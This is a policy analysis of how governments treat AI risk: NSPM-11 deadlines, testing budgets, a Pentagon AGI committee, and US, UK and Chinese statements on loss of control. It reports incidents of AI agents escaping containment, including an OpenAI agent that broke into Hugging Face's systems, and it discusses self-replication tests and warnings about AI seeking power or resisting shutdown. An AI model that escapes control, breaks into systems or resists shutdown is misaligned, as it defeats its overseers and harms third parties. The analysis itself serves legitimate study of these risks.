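NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, set 11 tasks with deadlines of 90 or 120 days (3 September or 3 October). The right-hand column lists evidence an outsider might find if officials had done the work.

| Task | Due | Possible public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons | 3 September | A new directive and a briefing to Congress |
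| Issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | The policy, if it is unclassified |
| Issue a classified annex | 3 September | None |
| Draw up a plan for computing power | 3 September | Budget requests for new facilities |
| Revise purchasing rules so that agencies get new models faster | 3 October | New contract rules |
| Form partnerships to protect American AI companies | 3 October | Company announcements |
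| Start sharing data and models between agencies | 3 October | Little or none |
| Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | 3 October | Recruitment notices |
| Develop and introduce a training curriculum | 3 October | Courses |
| Write a joint strategy on managing AI risk | 3 October | The strategy, after White House review |
| Submit standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | The methods, "where appropriate" |

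Updating the weapons directive, 3000.09, is the easiest task to check. The existing version is public, and Congress requires the Pentagon to brief its defense committees within 30 days of any change (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). In early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon seemed not to have announced an update.

Officials may have missed the deadline because they didn't care about the safeguards, or because they cared enough to argue about them. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth about the danger of rewriting the policy in such a "compressed" period. A delay would reassure someone who shared his worry.

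Trump didn't order officials to announce their progress, so it is unclear how many of the other ten deadlines they met. The National Security Agency's September advisory on Chinese companies copying American models is the sort of help the partnerships were supposed to provide, but it doesn't show that the partnerships exist.

Meeting some of the deadlines would also prove very little. Officials had to "initiate efforts to establish" the expert reserve, which they could do by holding a meeting. They could meet the deadline for testing methods by submitting a document to the White House. Introducing a curriculum within 120 days was harder because it required teachers and students.

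### "Subject to the availability of appropriations"

Near the end of NSPM-11, Trump made the memorandum "subject to the availability of appropriations." Presidents put this phrase in almost every order of this kind. Under the Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money they don't have. An agency without funds for a task can therefore leave it undone without disobeying the president. Trump also hasn't promised to ask Congress for the money.

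The phrase appears in two other passages of the memorandum. One is about computing facilities and a range for testing AI, and the other is an instruction to agencies to develop capabilities and good practices in controlling AI. The repetition adds nothing legally, since the general clause already covers both passages. The drafters may have repeated the phrase because they expected these tasks in particular to need new money, or because an office that would have to pay for them asked for the extra protection.

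The sentence just before the second passage directs agencies to "prioritize" research on making AI reliable and controllable. It has no funding condition of its own, but an agency can put a subject at the top of its research list and still spend very little on it.

Officials can sometimes fund a program without a new appropriation, so a lack of money doesn't always fully explain inaction. IFP points out that NIST's leaders have considerable freedom over about 70 percent of a $1.1 billion research account. Raising the testing center's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of that flexible money. This might anger the legislators who wrote "up to $10,000,000," and it would leave less for other laboratories. But if the administration neither tries it nor asks Congress for permission, that is some evidence of how it ranks testing against NIST's other work.

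### A committee on artificial general intelligence

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense policy act, required the secretary of defense to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It put the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. The committee must plan for systems "that approach or achieve" AGI, study what adversaries might do with them, and consider how people could override them. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

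The committee has no staff or budget of its own. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public indication that the Pentagon had established the committee or that it had met, and none seems to have emerged since. The Pentagon doesn't have to announce either event. If the Pentagon met the April deadline, the committee should have held at least two meetings by October.

Basumallik and colleagues warn that the senior officials on the committee may leave the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the hard disagreements. The law names 13 posts, including the second-ranking officer of every service, and the people in them have little spare time. At least one legislator is paying attention, though. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days and suggested topics including competition with China.

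The law is better evidence of what some legislators believe than of what the Pentagon believes. Senator Mike Rounds's original bill, introduced in July 2025, called the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Congress, 2025). The final version has a vaguer name and a wider subject, "advanced artificial intelligence capabilities," but still includes AGI in the list of duties. Some members wanted to go further, and an amendment filed in June 2026 proposed a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" in the Pentagon (House Rules Committee, 2026).

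Creating a committee without a budget commits a government to little, so it is weak evidence of what officials believe. The January report should be more useful, because the law requires a strategy that covers funding, staff, infrastructure and measurable goals, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If officials give a sum and say which program it should be taken from, they probably take the subject seriously. Readers would learn almost nothing from a statement that AGI will require "appropriate resources."

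Deadlines can also be compared. In the same act, Congress told the Pentagon to create a team to assess the AI models it already uses. The team has until June 2027 to design its method, and the Pentagon has until January 2028, about two years after the act became law, to assess its major systems. Models that are still in research or have fewer than 500 users a year don't count as major. Trump gave agencies 120 days to speed up their purchases of new models. The comparison is imperfect because the deadlines came from different branches of government, and careful assessment takes longer than changing purchasing rules. Even so, the Pentagon could buy several generations of new models before it has to finish assessing the major systems it already uses.

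### Why officials may worry and spend little

The Pentagon requested 1,340 times as much for autonomy as the center gets, but most of that difference reflects what the two activities cost. Testing needs specialists and computers, while the Pentagon has to buy thousands of aircraft and boats. One F-35A fighter costs about as much as the $84 million a year that IFP wants for the center. Even if Congress provided that amount, the autonomy request would still be 160 times as large.

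Comparing a budget with the cost of the job is more useful. The center's $10 million is 12 percent of IFP's estimate, and the president's request for 2027 is 32 percent. But IFP also priced a more limited center, which would run basic tests and write basic standards, at $26 million a year, and the request would cover all of that. An official who thought basic tests were enough could fairly say that the president had asked for full funding.

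Regulation can cost the government even less. A law that required companies to test their models would put most of the expense on the companies, and the government might need only a few dozen inspectors. A government that took the danger very seriously could pass such a law and leave its AI safety budget almost unchanged, so a reader who looked only at spending would miss the law. In September 2026 Trump took a milder approach and asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. This also costs the government almost nothing, but it is much weaker evidence of worry than a binding law would be, because companies can ignore it without penalty.

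Budgets also lag behind beliefs. Agencies usually begin work on a budget more than a year before the money arrives. The $27 million request predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two models that IFP describes as a significant jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, used the case to argue for more testing. Unless the White House amends its fiscal 2027 request, the first regular budget request that could reflect the incident is the one for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027.

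The funding in a bill can be far less than its sponsor thinks necessary. Obernolte sponsored a bill that would give the center $20 million a year, less than the president had requested, but he told Kratsios at the July hearing that the center would eventually need close to $100 million. He had proposed that sum in committee, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed.

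Some spending is secret, and part of the government's AI testing takes place in intelligence agencies that don't publish detailed budgets, so the public figures are a minimum.

Officials may also believe a danger is real but think money won't help. A small country's ministers might be certain that a war between China and the United States would ruin their country, yet budget nothing to prevent it. AI testing is limited partly by the number of people who know how to do it. Kratsios agreed at the hearing that the center could use more money, but said the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. IFP's model uses a salary of $195,200 for a technical employee, and IFP says senior researchers would need more than the usual federal limit. If the center can't hire these people, it may be unable to spend extra money.

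For these reasons, a small budget should only moderately lower a reader's estimate of how worried a government is. Suppose the invented government from the earlier examples, which has a 30 percent chance of taking some AI risk seriously, gives its testing office very little money. If a worried government would do this 60 percent of the time and an unworried one 90 percent of the time, the estimate falls from 30 percent to 22 percent. It should fall further if the office had qualified applicants and asked for more money, and ministers refused it after a serious accident.

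A budget cut can be more informative than a low budget, because someone had to choose it, but the reason may have nothing to do with AI. For fiscal 2027, Trump proposed cutting about $707 million from CISA, the cybersecurity agency, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). The cut is about 44 times the $16 million increase he proposed for the testing center. It seems at odds with his administration's warnings about AI-enabled hacking, since CISA helps defend power grids, hospitals and other civilian networks. But Trump's officials had quarreled with CISA since his first term over its work on elections and disinformation, and had also tried to cut its budget the year before, so the proposal may reflect that quarrel more than their view of cyberattacks.

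### Why a large budget may have little to do with fear of AI

Logan and Friedman acknowledged that contractors and congressional districts influence budgets. Companies that sell AI influence them too. Rivalry with China would also be enough to explain a large autonomy budget. An official who expected China to deploy many drones would want American drones whether he thought they were safe, unreliable or dangerous.

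These motives can affect testing budgets too. By August 2026, OpenAI had publicly asked for more money for the center. The company may honestly want better tests, and it would be accepting scrutiny of its own products. It may also prefer one federal tester to different rules in 50 states, or expect that smaller competitors would find the tests harder to pass. Scale has a more direct interest. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests "over and over again" in any field the government cared about.

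The proposed $16 million increase in the center's budget would pay for rapid tests of advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models, and comparisons of American and foreign progress. Some of that money reflects competition with China, so the full increase is not evidence that the administration fears AI itself.

If the invented government gives its testing office a large budget, the estimated probability that it is worried rises from 30 percent to 63 percent. This uses the earlier figures, in which a worried government funds the office this well 40 percent of the time and an unworried one 10 percent. If companies are lobbying hard for the office, an unworried government might do so 30 percent of the time, and the same budget would raise the estimate only to 36 percent, no more than a printed warning did.

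How an office spends its money can help show whether the motive is rivalry or fear of the technology. If Congress gave the American center $100 million and it spent most of that on finding faults in Chinese models, rivalry would be enough to explain it. If the center instead spent the money testing whether American models obey their operators, published the failures, and kept its funding after the companies complained, fear of the technology would be a better explanation.

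## A worked case: do governments believe AI could escape human control?

Officials in Washington, London and Beijing have all published statements about keeping AI under human control. These statements can be read in at least three ways. Some readers take them as proof that governments fear losing control of AI.

On the escape reading, officials think loss of control is likely and harmful enough to plan for. On the reliability reading, they want their own systems to follow instructions, a requirement they would also apply to a missile. On the boilerplate reading, nobody thought much about the wording.

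| Reading | What officials would write | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Specific mechanisms, such as a system copying itself or resisting shutdown | Test for those mechanisms and hold back models that fail |
| Reliability | Performance standards, contract terms, rules about who is in command | Test for errors and buy from several suppliers |
| Boilerplate | General phrases that recur from one document to the next | Nothing in particular |

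Different offices in one government can fit different rows. The verdicts below therefore concern official judgments, unless they mention someone's private views.

### Gabbard's sentence

In March 2026 Gabbard told the Senate that humans must remain in control of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people." She changed other parts of her prepared statement but kept this warning. She put "the IC assesses" before each of the two preceding sentences but not before the warning. Because she used the phrase unevenly, its absence is at most weak evidence that the agencies hadn't formally adopted the warning.

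ODNI's prepared text gives a better idea of where the warning came from. The warning is the second half of a sentence that first defines AI as a technology that lets machines simulate human abilities, including autonomy. The drafters reasoned that humans must stay in control of AI because it is that kind of technology. They cited no incident, system or date, although two paragraphs earlier they had cited a real case from August 2025 to support a point about hacking. They might have read secret reports of AI systems resisting their operators, but they could also have written this sentence from the definition alone.

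The sentence could also describe AI that is still under an adversary's control. It ends with "across all domains," which is military shorthand for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A Chinese drone that chose its own targets could violate American interests autonomously while doing exactly what Beijing wanted. But Gabbard spoke of humans remaining in control of the machines, which is an odd way to describe drones that obey an enemy. The escape reading fits her words best, if they were chosen carefully.

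The annual assessment she was presenting is little help because the U.S. Intelligence Community limited it mainly to the coming year. Analysts who expected loss of control in the 2030s would have had little reason to discuss it at length.

### Who is supposed to be in control

In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, Trump required military and intelligence systems to be controllable and steerable. The White House defined steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. People who train AI models use this kind of language, which would be out of place in a description of a missile. The definition is close to what researchers call alignment, getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The drafters evidently knew something about the field, which counts against reading the requirement as boilerplate.

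But the definition leaves open who sets the objectives. In the same paragraph that requires steerable systems, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system. He had a recent reason to worry about suppliers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that contract talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic broke down early in the year over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. A model that refuses a commander's order because its maker trained it to refuse is aligned with its maker's objectives, but the commander can't use it for that task. "Steerable" may therefore mean, in large part, that the government rather than the supplier decides what the model will do.

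The ban also stops the developer from keeping its own means of shutting a model down, which an official who feared escape might want in case the military's failed. That official might still support the ban if he thought a supplier was more likely to misuse an off switch than the military was to need one. So the ban only slightly favors the reliability reading.

Other definitions in the memorandum more strongly suggest that its drafters were not worried about escape. The White House defined "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. A system that performed well while disobeying its operators would not clearly count as an incident. "AI security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, that is, protecting AI from people. The joint strategy on AI risk that Trump ordered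 has the same stated purpose. These were natural places to mention escape, but the public text doesn't mention it in any of them.

Demands for control over AI also predate the current alarm. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI, including that systems be "governable," meaning that people could detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for research on controlling AI because developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes models hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake. That passage presents unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI.

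Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who used to run the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense that NSPM-11 was not "a dramatic break" with Biden's policy and that it emphasized the right things about testing and control. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, compared the memorandum and an executive order from the same week with Trump's 2025 policy and described them as "a more cautious, custodial stance." Shanahan and Klare can both be right, since they were comparing the memorandum with different policies.

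The most candid American statement on the subject is in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Officials had little to gain by admitting that they would field imperfectly aligned systems, so this is better evidence of what they believe than another promise to keep AI under control. They knew about the problem and considered delay the greater risk. They didn't say whether "imperfect alignment" meant a model that makes mistakes or one that escapes human control, though the phrase would be oddly mild for an escape.

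A reader can roughly estimate how these two texts should change the probabilities of three hypotheses. The reader multiplies each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent. All the inputs here are guesses.

| | Escape | Reliability | Boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of Gabbard's sentence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
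| Estimate after her sentence | 38% | 48% | 14% |
| Chance of NSPM-11's wording | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Estimate after both | 35% | 60% | 5% |

Gabbard's sentence nearly doubles the estimate for escape, and the memorandum nearly rules out the boilerplate reading. The result depends heavily on how her sentence was written. If one staff member added it and nobody else considered it, it was about equally likely on all three readings, and the estimate for escape after both texts would be 20 percent.

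### When a model did escape

On 21 July 2026, about six weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped control during a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House's reaction is useful evidence because officials had to respond to a real case.

Within two days, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026). The same report describes a bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in a loss-of-control scenario, which they define as a model taking dangerous actions that its developer did not expect. Trump said his administration was weighing controls but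 had to stay ahead of China, and he called AI "bigger than anything ever was" (Sinkewicz, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*, 2026).

On 4 August officials met the leading AI companies to discuss a framework under which the government would review advanced models before launch. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the talks to incidents in which models "seemingly went rogue." Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the framework is voluntary and that the government has kept the details to itself, which has annoyed smaller AI companies. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the White House announced an accord with the industry in late September, and that the vice president praised working with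 companies rather than regulating them.

After July, no senior official could easily treat loss of control as just a phrase. But officials responded to an actual escape with measures that companies are free to abandon. They might have done so because they feared escape but feared falling behind China more, or because they saw the incident as an ordinary security failure at one company. Their response somewhat raises the estimated probability that governments believe AI could escape, perhaps from 35 percent to 45.

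### What practitioners say in confidence

Many people work on a public text before it is released, so it helps to know what people in the field say when they won't be quoted by name. The best evidence of this kind is a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work at or with the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute collected confidential answers from 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were serving or had served in the U.S. government, for a median of ten years.

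| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median answer 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| Respondents who put that chance at 10% or more | 87% |
| Respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% |
| Respondents who ranked hostile misuse of AI among the top three threats | 72% |
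| Respondents who ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three | 39% |

These opinions are much stronger than anything in the official texts. They can't be a reaction to the OpenAI incident, because the survey closed six days before the company disclosed it.

The sample was far from random, though. The institute invited 350 people through professional contacts and recommendations, offered $150 each, and heard back from about a third. Of the respondents, 85 percent worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it. Suppose all 111 respondents answered the question about control, and the other 239 people would all have put the chance below 10 percent. Then the share putting it at 10 percent or more would drop from 87 percent of respondents to 28 percent of those invited.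 The true share among those invited is presumably somewhere in between, and even 28 percent would be a sizable minority.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, also has a stake. It ran a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its sponsorship may have affected who agreed to take part and which questions they were asked, though it doesn't make the answers false.

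It is also unclear what respondents thought they were predicting. The question in the report concerns AI that "operates outside human control." The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds that there would be no way to regain control. The difference is large, because an agent that escaped control for an afternoon would fit only the report's wording. The other answers suggest that many respondents had something survivable in mind. Their median estimate of the chance of losing control within ten years was one in three, but only 40 percent of them put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent or more.

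The press release also misstates the main result. It reports that 33 percent of respondents expected loss of control within ten years, but 33 percent was the median probability they gave. Another widely quoted figure is that 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That is 61 percent of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, who make up 31 percent of the full sample.

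Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also don't separate serving officials from former ones, and only about 20 of their survey respondents had worked in the intelligence agencies that Gabbard spoke for. The answers are good evidence that many people around American national security privately take loss of control seriously, but weaker evidence of what the people who approve official documents today believe.

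Two former Biden officials who have spoken on the record seem to have believed that powerful AI was close, which is different from believing that it would escape human control. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI in the White House, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would probably arrive during Trump's term. He disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" but thought it would fit. Much of the conversation was about staying ahead of China, and Klein pressed him on why the administration hadn't prepared more for job losses. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned in an interview with Axios as he left office that the next few years could decide whether AI led to catastrophe. Both men were defending their records, and neither had made testing permanently compulsory while in office.

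An official who asks for controllable systems may have both escape and reliability in mind. Shanahan, for example, approved of the memorandum's language on control as sound engineering. Three months later, he and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, wrote in a foreword to the survey that experts still could not agree on whether a loss of control "would even be visible before it mattered."

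The reliability reading is therefore still slightly more likely than the escape reading to describe the official US position, at a little over 50 percent against about 45 percent. It is much more likely, at perhaps 85 percent, that a substantial number of US officials privately regard escape as a serious danger.

The next Annual Threat Assessment, due in early 2027, could overturn the first of these verdicts. Jay Clayton, who replaced Gabbard as director of national intelligence, will be responsible for it. Trump has also put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force," according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). If the assessment only repeats the old line about control, readers will learn little. If the agencies instead judge, with a stated level of confidence, that AI systems have begun to resist their operators, the evidence would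 clearly favor the escape reading.

Alarming vocabulary alone should not count as evidence that a government believes AI could escape human control, because Trump ordered US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." He gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

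### Britain: a sentence from 2021

Britain's National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, said that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence." Hardly any voters were asking about this, no ally was demanding it, and no British agency yet had an AI testing budget to protect, so somebody in government probably wrote the sentence because they believed it. But the strategy was mostly about skills, investment and regulation, and colleagues could have let one sentence through without agreeing with it.

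Later texts suggest that more people came to agree. In a March 2023 white paper on regulation, ministers gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a high-impact but low-probability danger. That October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in a speech that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases, and added that people shouldn't lose sleep over it. The government's science office said in a paper that month that it could not rule out an existential threat, though it noted that many experts thought one very unlikely. In November, Britain persuaded more than two dozen governments, including those of the United States and China, to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent."

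Unlike boilerplate, the wording changed each time, and officials kept adding a rough likelihood, which someone who only wants to sound concerned doesn't need. "Serious but improbable" is also an awkward message for a politician, because it alarms some listeners without interesting the others.

The risk registers are weaker evidence that the government believes AI could escape human control. In the August 2023 register, the Cabinet Office gave disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of AI's dangers, although Sunak warned about loss of control within three months. In July 2025, the Cabinet Office moved AI and the other long-running risks into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, again without scores. In the 2025 National Security Strategy, ministers presented AI mainly as a source of economic and military advantage. Someone who read only these general documents might conclude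 that the government's 2021 belief had faded.

Matt Clifford's career suggests another explanation. In June 2023, while advising Sunak on AI, he said in a television interview that systems able to kill many people might be only two years away. He later complained that the headlines had left out his caveats. In January 2025 the new Labour government published his AI Opportunities Action Plan, which makes 50 recommendations, mostly about computing power, data and the use of AI. Clifford may not have changed his mind in between. The government had asked him for a plan for growth, and another office was by then responsible for the danger.

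That office was the AI Security Institute, and its work is the best evidence of what the British government believes. In December 2025 it reported that leading models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet had risen from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent. Staff who cared only about reliability would have no reason to design such tests. In August 2026 the institute published an incident report that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list among the cases of models breaking through boundaries and acting against real systems. The institute took some risk by publishing it, because it depends on the trust of ministers and AI companies.

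The main evidence against this belief is the British government's failure to legislate. In July 2024 the new government promised to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Ministers were trying to attract investment and keep on good terms with Washington, so they may have been worried about AI escaping control and still thought a bill would do too much damage to those aims. At the least, they didn't expect an escape soon enough to put a bill first.

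The escape reading therefore fits Britain best, in Sunak's mild version, which treats escape as an unlikely disaster that the state should study. It seems reasonable to be about 75 percent confident that this is the official position, and much less confident that the current cabinet would give up anything important because of it. This verdict would be reversed if the secret National Security Risk Assessment turned out to contain no loss-of-control scenario, or if ministers turned out to have ended the institute's work on control while continuing its tests for weapons and hacking.

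### China: explicit words and an ambiguous vocabulary

Chinese authorities have written more explicitly about escape than either Western government. In September 2024 a standards committee under the country's internet regulator issued an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. These are the specific mechanisms that the escape reading predicts.

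A second version followed in September 2025. It repeats much of the first version's warning. The repetition adds little evidence, but the changes are more informative. The drafters added the possibility that AI's intelligence could suddenly leap beyond what anyone expected. They also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's basic principles, linked it to human survival, and called for emergency means of stopping a system.

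Skeptics have three main reasons to doubt that the Chinese leadership shares the drafters' fear. The first is that the key Chinese terms are ambiguous. *Shikong*, "losing control," is also used of cars, fires and crowds, and the news site that reported the OpenAI incident used it in its headline. *Kekong*, "controllable," is part of a phrase that Beijing has used for years to mean technology that doesn't depend on foreigners. *Anquan* means both safety and security. When Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, he could have meant that it must not escape human control, that it must not break down, that Americans must not be able to cut it off, or that it must not undermine the Communist Party.

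Another reason for doubt is that some of these statements were addressed to foreigners. The committee published its framework in English as well as Chinese, and at Davos in January 2025 Chinese vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without being sure of the brakes. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how far apart the US and Chinese governments have since moved. China is behind in advanced chips and would benefit if the leader slowed down, so it has a motive to stress shared dangers whether or not it fears them. Xi's remarks to the Politburo are harder to explain this way, because he was addressing his own officials, but they were also much vaguer than the framework.

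The third and most persuasive reason is that the framework, which contains the vivid language about machines seizing power, is not legally binding. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do bind companies, and much of what they require concerns content, including political content. When legislators added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026, they called for risk monitoring and safety supervision in general terms.

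Those who think China's concern is sincere point to how its policy has been changing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in August 2024 that worries about extreme risks had spread from leading Chinese scientists, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, into policy circles. A month earlier, the Communist Party's Central Committee had called for a system to supervise AI safety. China also tends to try out ideas in standards and guidelines before making them law, so a non-binding framework may be an early stage of regulation. Britain and the United States have no binding rules against AI escaping human control either, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of such rules as proof of insincerity only in China.

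The dispute is about whose belief matters. The technical experts who drafted the framework probably worry about escape, since they added detail that diplomacy didn't require. The leaders who would have to slow down Chinese companies have shown more interest in reliability, independence from foreign suppliers and political control. For the government as a whole, the escape and reliability readings each have about a 45 percent chance of being right, and the boilerplate reading has about 10 percent. Confidence in these figures should be low, because nobody seems to have published a confidential survey of Chinese officials like the American one, and former officials there seldom give frank interviews.

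In August 2026, according to a *WIRED* report that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot also escaped containment. Chinese regulators' response will be a good test of the escape reading. That reading would become much more likely if they required developers to test for self-copying and resistance to shutdown before release, and delayed a leading company's model because it failed. A leaked instruction to write the passages on loss of control for foreign readers would be equally strong evidence against it.
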